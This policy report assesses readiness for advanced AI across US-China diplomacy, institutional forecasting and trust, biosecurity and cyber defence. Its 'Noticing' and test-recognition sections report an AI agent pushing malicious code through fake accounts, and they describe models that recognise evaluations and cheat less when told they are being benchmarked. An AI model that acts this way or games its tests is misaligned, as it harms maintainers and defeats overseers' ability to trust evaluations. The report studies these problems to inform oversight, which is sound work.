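The channel could become a safeguard, but its terms are vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nobody outside the two governments could tell, for instance, whether an event like July's break-in at Hugging Face would call for a warning. If the governments published a threshold and the results of regular test calls, observers could score the channel.

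*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Even without a treaty, each side could better judge the other's safety claims if both used similar tests. But sharing a method does not oblige anyone to use it, or to hold back a model that fails.

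After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying in one place that the agreement covers "any military decisions" made by AI, and in another that it covers only a "major military operation". Whether a drone may choose its own target could depend on which version is right. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise is broader but equally hard to check. At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

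The US imposes the strictest rules in its relationship with China alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. These controls are legally binding, but the US uses them to compete with China. Bessent defended keeping the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models.

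Export controls could still help bring about an agreement, because the United States can offer access to chips in return for limits and inspections, though that offer may lose value with time. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own, and judged China to be "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has some years to make such a trade. It will have less to offer if China catches up sooner, and the supply chain that makes AI easier to control than most technologies will run through more countries.

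## Institutional epistemics: whether institutions see what is coming

Institutional epistemics is how well institutions find out what is true, forecast, and change course in response to evidence. For example, the new channel between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning only after somebody has noticed an incident and judged it serious. This takes four steps: noticing a problem, forecasting where it will lead, agreeing on it widely enough to decide, and acting. Each step needs its own measure, because an institution can forecast well and then ignore the forecast.

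### Noticing

This step can be measured by the time from an event to its detection and the time from detection to a public report. For example, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people outside the tests (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported the incident publicly in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened control of the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and cleared most evaluations to resume, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

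Companies are disclosing more too. In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by AI models and introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases, as Chan reported in *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*.

Nobody can calculate a delay for a problem that nobody found. Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count fish, and their capture-recapture method could help here. If two reviewers independently search the same records and find n₁ and n₂ incidents, with m incidents on both lists, the estimated total is:

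N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The reviewers have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely when an AI model hides its behaviour well.

Hidden behaviour by AI models is a growing concern. Overseers often monitor one model by having another review its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

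### Models that recognise tests

Governments and developers also rely on testing models before release, but a test is informative only if safe and unsafe models tend to get different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, a pass raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to 83%. But if an unsafe model can recognise the test and behave well enough to pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 54%.

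Recognising a test does no harm unless the model also changes its behaviour. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always suspected a test, but this doesn't show what the model would have done otherwise. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

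Two teams tried to measure the change in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

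*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared the safety decisions of six models in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, because peralice's prompt told the model both that it was in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. Together, the two studies suggest that a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

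This ambiguity already affects how experts read results. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment. Evidence from real use is harder for a model to game, but much of it arrives only after release.

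### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters get better average scores if they are confident only when they have reason to be. Averages from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some sets are easier than others.

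Combining people's forecasts usually improves them. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives combined scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters. However, according to the same paper, tournament questions are unusually clear-cut. A question like "Is this technology getting out of hand?" has no definite answer, unlike "Will this country enter a recession next year?"

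### The record on AI

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results, all of which happened.

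| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so their low forecast does not simply reflect scepticism of technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current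 trends. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so the experts' better record on AI benchmarks does little to support their views on catastrophe.

One unexpectedly fast trend could have made all four AI questions come out the same way, so they are not independent tests. More recent forecasters knew about that trend and still underestimated it. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts.

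| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
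| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027.

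Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, so their errors were more about what AI can do than about how quickly the economy changes.

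Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions. The misses include a prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

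### What the November revisions mean for planning

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts of AI milestones much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

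The revision relies heavily on METR's estimate, which has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It was also the third time that year that the group had shortened its timelines. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, but they fit the longer record.

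A consistent error matters more to a planner than a random one. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability in 48 months and a rule takes 31 months to make, which was California's response lag. The government seems to have 17 months to spare. If the capability arrives a third sooner, in 32 months, the government has one month to spare.

Planners might overcorrect if they moved every date forward. Todd had already adjusted for past errors by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate. A safer approach is to start cheap, slow preparations early and tie costly measures to events. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it does more than half of AI research. They also note that annual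 assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

### Agreement and trust

The gap between groups' answers to the same question measures how much they agree. In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Few comparable figures exist for officials, who make many of the decisions.

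Superforecasters, experts and the public largely agreed that AI would advance more slowly than it did, so a small gap between their views is not always a good sign. An indicator of agreement should therefore show improvement only when opinions converge in response to evidence.

Most people can't check evidence about AI themselves, so whether they accept it depends on whom they trust. The longest-running American surveys show large declines in trust.

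| Survey question | High point | More recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time (National Election Study, later Pew) | 77% in 1964 | 17% in 2025 |
| Have a great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media (Gallup) | 72% in 1976 | 28% in 2025 |
| Have a great deal or fair amount of confidence in scientists (Pew) | 87% in 2020 | 76% in 2024 |

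Americans still trust scientists far more than they trust government or the media, but a partisan gap has opened. In 2024, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans expressed confidence in scientists. That gap could make scientific warnings about AI easier for one party to dismiss.

Trends in trust are more varied in other countries. Valgarðsson and colleagues combined surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. In democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine percentage points from 1990 to 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13. High trust helped in the pandemic, but trust in an institution that is wrong only spreads its errors. A better goal than raising trust is for institutions to deserve it and for people to be able to tell which ones do.

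### Acting on what is known

A good measure of this step is the time between a credible warning and a recorded decision in response, even a decision to do nothing. Another is the share of an agency's forecasts that it later scores for accuracy.

Governments have known for a decade how to forecast better. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team improved its accuracy by training forecasters, grouping them in teams, tracking their scores and giving more weight to the best forecasters. Governments have adopted these methods unevenly. American intelligence agencies closed their internal prediction market in 2020, the same year that British officials started a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar.

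Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the danger would differ with and without a new rule. Even with better forecasts, officials may lack the power to respond. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, but states that AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers. AISI could change its own tests within about two months of finding a fault, but it can only try to persuade the industry to change its practices.

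### AI as forecaster, fact-checker and persuader

AI could give officials much cheaper forecasts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, which had a Brier score of 0.101. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of 0 means the two groups performed equally, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is not statistically significant.

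The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, so the humans had no chance to improve. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus's live contests. A more important limit for governments is that these contests use ordinary questions rather than the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues want officials to use. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

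AI can also help people forecast. In an experiment with 991 people that Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2025, access to an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident helped.

Results on AI fact-checking are mixed. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied the fact-checks that X users requested from chatbots in 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, two chatbots agreed with professional fact-checkers about 55% and 58% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64% of the time. The researchers also ran an experiment in which reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional ones do. However, in a 2024 experiment with an older model, DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed true headlines less when the AI had wrongly labelled them false.

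AI models can persuade people of true or false claims. Costello and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs. These last two results are encouraging, but only if whoever controls the model wants it to be accurate.

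Commercial and political pressure may have the opposite effect. A study by AISI and academic colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that trained a model only to persuade could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

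Most of these experiments measure individuals, but a society can reason worse even if each member gets better advice. Combining forecasts works because people make partly different mistakes. If millions of people and most ministries consult the same few models, their mistakes will be more alike. Adding bots doesn't guarantee diversity or quality. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Experts already rely on AI for this kind of work. Language models did the main drafting of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, while people directed and fact-checked it.

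### The direction of each step

Institutions' ability to notice what is coming is probably getting worse relative to what AI requires. Reporting has improved, but it can't make up for models becoming harder to monitor and test.

Forecasting is improving. Good forecasts are becoming cheap to produce, and forecasters have a clear record of their past errors to learn from. But forecasting could still improve too slowly if AI research accelerates as much as the AI Futures Project expects.

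Agreement has become harder to reach in the United States, where trust has fallen furthest in the institutions that would have to explain and enforce a decision. The evidence for a worldwide decline in trust is weaker, and AI could make agreement easier or harder.

Institutions show little clear improvement in how they **act** on what they learn. Some correct their own mistakes within months, but governments still have no routine process for turning a credible forecast about AI into a binding decision.

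## Biosecurity: how fast an outbreak can be found and stopped

Biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops from dangerous biological agents, depends heavily on speed. A slow decision does more harm in an epidemic than in most emergencies, because infections multiply while officials deliberate.

Eradicating smallpox was the greatest success of outbreak control, but it took a decade. When the WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, and the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Smallpox was an unusually good target because a vaccine already existed, almost every patient had a visible rash and no animal carried the virus. A new or engineered pathogen may offer none of these advantages.

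Stopping such a pathogen takes a chain of defences.

| Link | Measure | Target or past result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Share of suppliers that screen, and how reliably they catch dangerous orders | Over 80% of suppliers by 2030 (target) |
| Detection | Days from first case to alarm | 7 days (target) |
| Countermeasures | Days from genetic sequence to authorised vaccine | 326 days (COVID-19) |
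| Protection | Days that mask stocks would last; share of buildings with clean air | Under 4 days of masks (United States, 2020) |
| Delivery | Time until the slowest region has adequate vaccine coverage | Over 2 years (COVID-19) |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen these orders compare each one with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. The virus's genetic material cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (IFP, 2026), a strategy by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

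NTI, the non-profit that co-produces the Global Health Security Index, estimates that companies in a voluntary screening consortium hold about 80% of the DNA synthesis market, so about one order in five probably goes unscreened. But an attacker can choose the supplier, so the share of suppliers that screen matters more than the share of orders that are screened. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and reports that several tests, most of them unpublished, found screening across the industry inadequate.

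IFP also modelled an attacker who may try more than one supplier. A simplified version shows why low coverage achieves so little. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order, and q the chance that a caught order ends the plot, for example through an arrest. If the attacker picks suppliers at random and keeps trying, then:

s = 1 − c × e

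chance of obtaining the DNA = s / (s + q × (1 − s))

If e is 90% and q is 50%, the attacker's chance of success is 95% when 10% of suppliers screen, 90% when 20% do, 44% when 80% do, and 18% when all do. However, an attacker who can tell which suppliers don't screen will succeed at any coverage short of 100%. IFP therefore prefers national mandates to public lists of the companies that screen.

The United States now has a DNA screening policy with outside checks. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it accepted the suppliers' own word that they did. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more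 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so the response lag since the poliovirus experiment is about 25 years.

Private laboratories and companies without federal money can still buy from anyone. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy also leaves out DNA-printing machines already in use, and NIST has no assured funding for its new duties. The policy may even make suppliers that don't screen orders easier to identify, since researchers need to know which suppliers hold a certificate. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft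 AI also called for mandatory screening in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

American rules alone can't secure the market, because only a quarter of gene-length suppliers are in the United States, while a third are in China. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the rules may lead suppliers elsewhere to adopt screening to keep American customers. IFP knows of at least one German company that has already improved its screening for this reason.

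### What a week of earlier detection is worth

If an outbreak doubles every T days, it grows over t days by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/T)

If cases double every five days, they multiply by 2^(7/5), or about 2.6, in a week, so 200 cases become 528. If local health workers can trace the contacts of 300 patients, they have a chance of containing the outbreak at the start of that week but not at the end. Weekly growth depends on the pathogen, and is a factor of 5 if cases double every three days but only 1.3 if they double every 20. Detecting an outbreak a week earlier doesn't help if officials then take a week longer to act.

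The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill around 10 December 2019, and Wuhan authorities announced a cluster of cases three weeks later, on 31 December. If cases double every five days, they grow 18-fold in three weeks. The West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. In 2021, Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. When Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 outbreaks in five countries, just over half met the detection target and about a quarter met all three targets.

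Those measures start from patients whom a doctor has seen. Testing sewage can reveal infections earlier, and by late 2022 the American wastewater network served roughly 40% of the population. But most sewage tests look for a short list of known viruses, so the number of testing sites overstates how well a country could detect a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

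The drawback of metagenomic sequencing is cost, because a rare virus makes up only a tiny fraction of the genetic material in a sample. As a rough rule, ten times as much sequencing can detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size. If cases double every five days, that means detecting it 5 × log₂(10), or about 17 days, earlier. Returning results a week sooner saves as much time as doing 2.6 times as much sequencing, and may be cheaper. A good indicator of metagenomic coverage would therefore combine the share of people covered, the depth of sequencing and the days from sample to result.

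### From 326 days to 100

The mumps vaccine, licensed in 1967, took about four years to develop and was long the fastest on record. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later. Design took almost none of that time. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the sequence's publication, and most of the remaining months went on trials and manufacturing.

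The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, a first treatment and vaccines ready within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. The British authorisation took 307 days from the WHO's declaration of an emergency on 30 January 2020, compared with 326 days from the sequence. A late declaration would make the same response look faster, so an index should also record the time from the sequence. CEPI's *100 Days Mission* estimates that meeting the target for COVID-19 could have prevented nearly 800 million infections by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone. CEPI funds epidemic vaccines, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the benefit would clearly have been large.

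Progress towards the target has slowed. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) includes its third annual scorecard, which covers 13 priority pathogens. In the 2024 financial year, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other pathogens that the previous scorecard had covered. Only one vaccine candidate, for mpox, entered the last phase of human trials. The previous scorecard had also found only one, according to Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*. For H5N1 bird flu, regulators have approved 18 vaccines, but no treatment is in human trials. Hantaan virus has no approved product and nothing in trials.

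Part of the recorded decline comes from changes in method. The scorecard removed candidates that had shown no activity for three years, and a change in who answered the funding survey exaggerated the fall for chikungunya. But the pipeline also shrank in a like-for-like comparison that excluded COVID-19 and the two newly added pathogens.

The scorecard's funding data end in 2024, before the largest cuts. That year, spending on platform technologies, which developers can adapt to many pathogens, rose by 21%. In August 2025, an American biodefence agency ended 22 projects using mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. The government valued the projects at $500 million, though the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect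 poorly against respiratory infections. Their protection against infection fades, but they prevented much severe illness, and few other kinds of vaccine can be redesigned as quickly.

These cuts matter beyond the United States because the US government was the largest funder for ten of the 13 pathogens. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that no other government is replacing that funding. The scorecard, one of the few regular measures of this link, may also lapse. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027, and in January 2026 the scorecard still had no agreed long-term host.

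### Protection and delivery

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late without other protection. If cases doubled every five days, they would double 20 times before the vaccine arrived, and one case would become about a million. No real outbreak grows unchecked for that long, but the calculation shows how much slowing the spread matters. If masks, cleaner air and fewer contacts stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become only 32.

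A stockpile's size is easy to express as days of supply. In March 2020, American officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need in a year of severe pandemic. That is less than four days' supply. To last until a vaccine arrived after 100 days, the stockpile would have to be about 27 times as large or consist of reusable respirators.

Cleaner indoor air works against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. In a well-mixed room, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the concentration of virus, though it does less for people talking face to face. Since 2023, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five air changes an hour. The share of schools, hospitals and care homes that meet this standard would be a useful indicator, but few governments collect it.

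Vaccine delivery was the slowest step in the response to COVID-19. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. IFP describes the rollout as the fastest in history, but says those countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A global average vaccination rate would hide that delay, so the measure should track the rate in the slowest region.

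### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Vaccine developers need samples and genetic sequences, which often come from countries that later wait longest for the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the start of 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to settle this dispute. Countries would share dangerous pathogens quickly, and participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

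The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt an annex with the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Governments missed the original date of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September 2026 they were still negotiating which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications. The High Seas Treaty, which also needed 60, took 2.6 years to take effect. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect around the start of 2030 if governments adopt the annex in May 2027.

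The United States will probably not join the agreement. In January 2025, Trump ordered the country out of the WHO and withdrew it from the negotiations. The withdrawal from the WHO took effect a year later. The WHO lost its largest donor, and the agreement now lacks one of the main countries where companies develop vaccines. American firms could still join the sharing system voluntarily, but their government would have no treaty duty to let doses leave the country in an emergency.

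### Whether AI helps attackers faster than defenders

AI can give people with little training much of the knowledge that once took years to acquire. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biosecurity problems. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with 57 participants.

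Sceptics reply that making a pathogen takes manual skill, which people learn by practice and often can't put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental support for the sceptics in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

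The trial had too few successes to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of success with AI runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the chance without it. Participants with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though this estimate was also uncertain. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

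Models have improved a great deal since then. An IFP article, whose authors' organisation co-funded the trial, expects it to be the last of its kind to find no substantial effect. The trial also included only novices. People with laboratory training already have the manual skill, so AI might help them more by filling gaps in their knowledge. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the new American policy will lead suppliers to screen every customer, which would make it harder for skilled people working alone to obtain DNA for an attack.

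*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats. AI can help design vaccines and track disease, and one study that IFP cites found that AI cut the cost of checking a DNA customer from $14.04 to $1.18. But Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in 2020, so faster design would save little of the 326 days. Trials, factories, treaties and deliveries take up most of the time, and attackers don't need regulatory approval or billions of doses.

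The need for biosecurity defences has probably grown faster than the defences since 2025, because the knowledge barrier has fallen, funding for countermeasures has shrunk, and the new screening rules have yet to take full effect. Attackers still need laboratory skill, which gives defenders some time, but nobody knows how much. Researchers could track this by repeating the laboratory trial every year with the latest models and including trained biologists as well as novices. A widening gap between participants with and without AI would be a much clearer warning than another high score on a written test.

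## Cyber defence: readiness under test now

Cyber defence gives faster feedback than any other component of readiness. If defences against AI-assisted hacking are inadequate, evidence should appear within weeks or months. Cyberattacks happen every day, defenders can count many of them, and criminals already use AI to carry them out, whereas biological attacks are too rare for researchers to learn much from counting them.

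Much of the contest between attackers and defenders is over vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make software do something its owner didn't intend. A patch is an update that removes such a flaw, but it protects only those who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many computers still lacked it 59 days later, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

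### The adaptation window

The leading AI developers keep their best models on their own servers, where they can refuse dangerous requests and block accounts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reach the same level later. The adaptation window is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who has a capability gets harder as developers multiply, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting access to a given capability also gets harder over time. Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost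 of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from criminals forever would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls that work less and less well.

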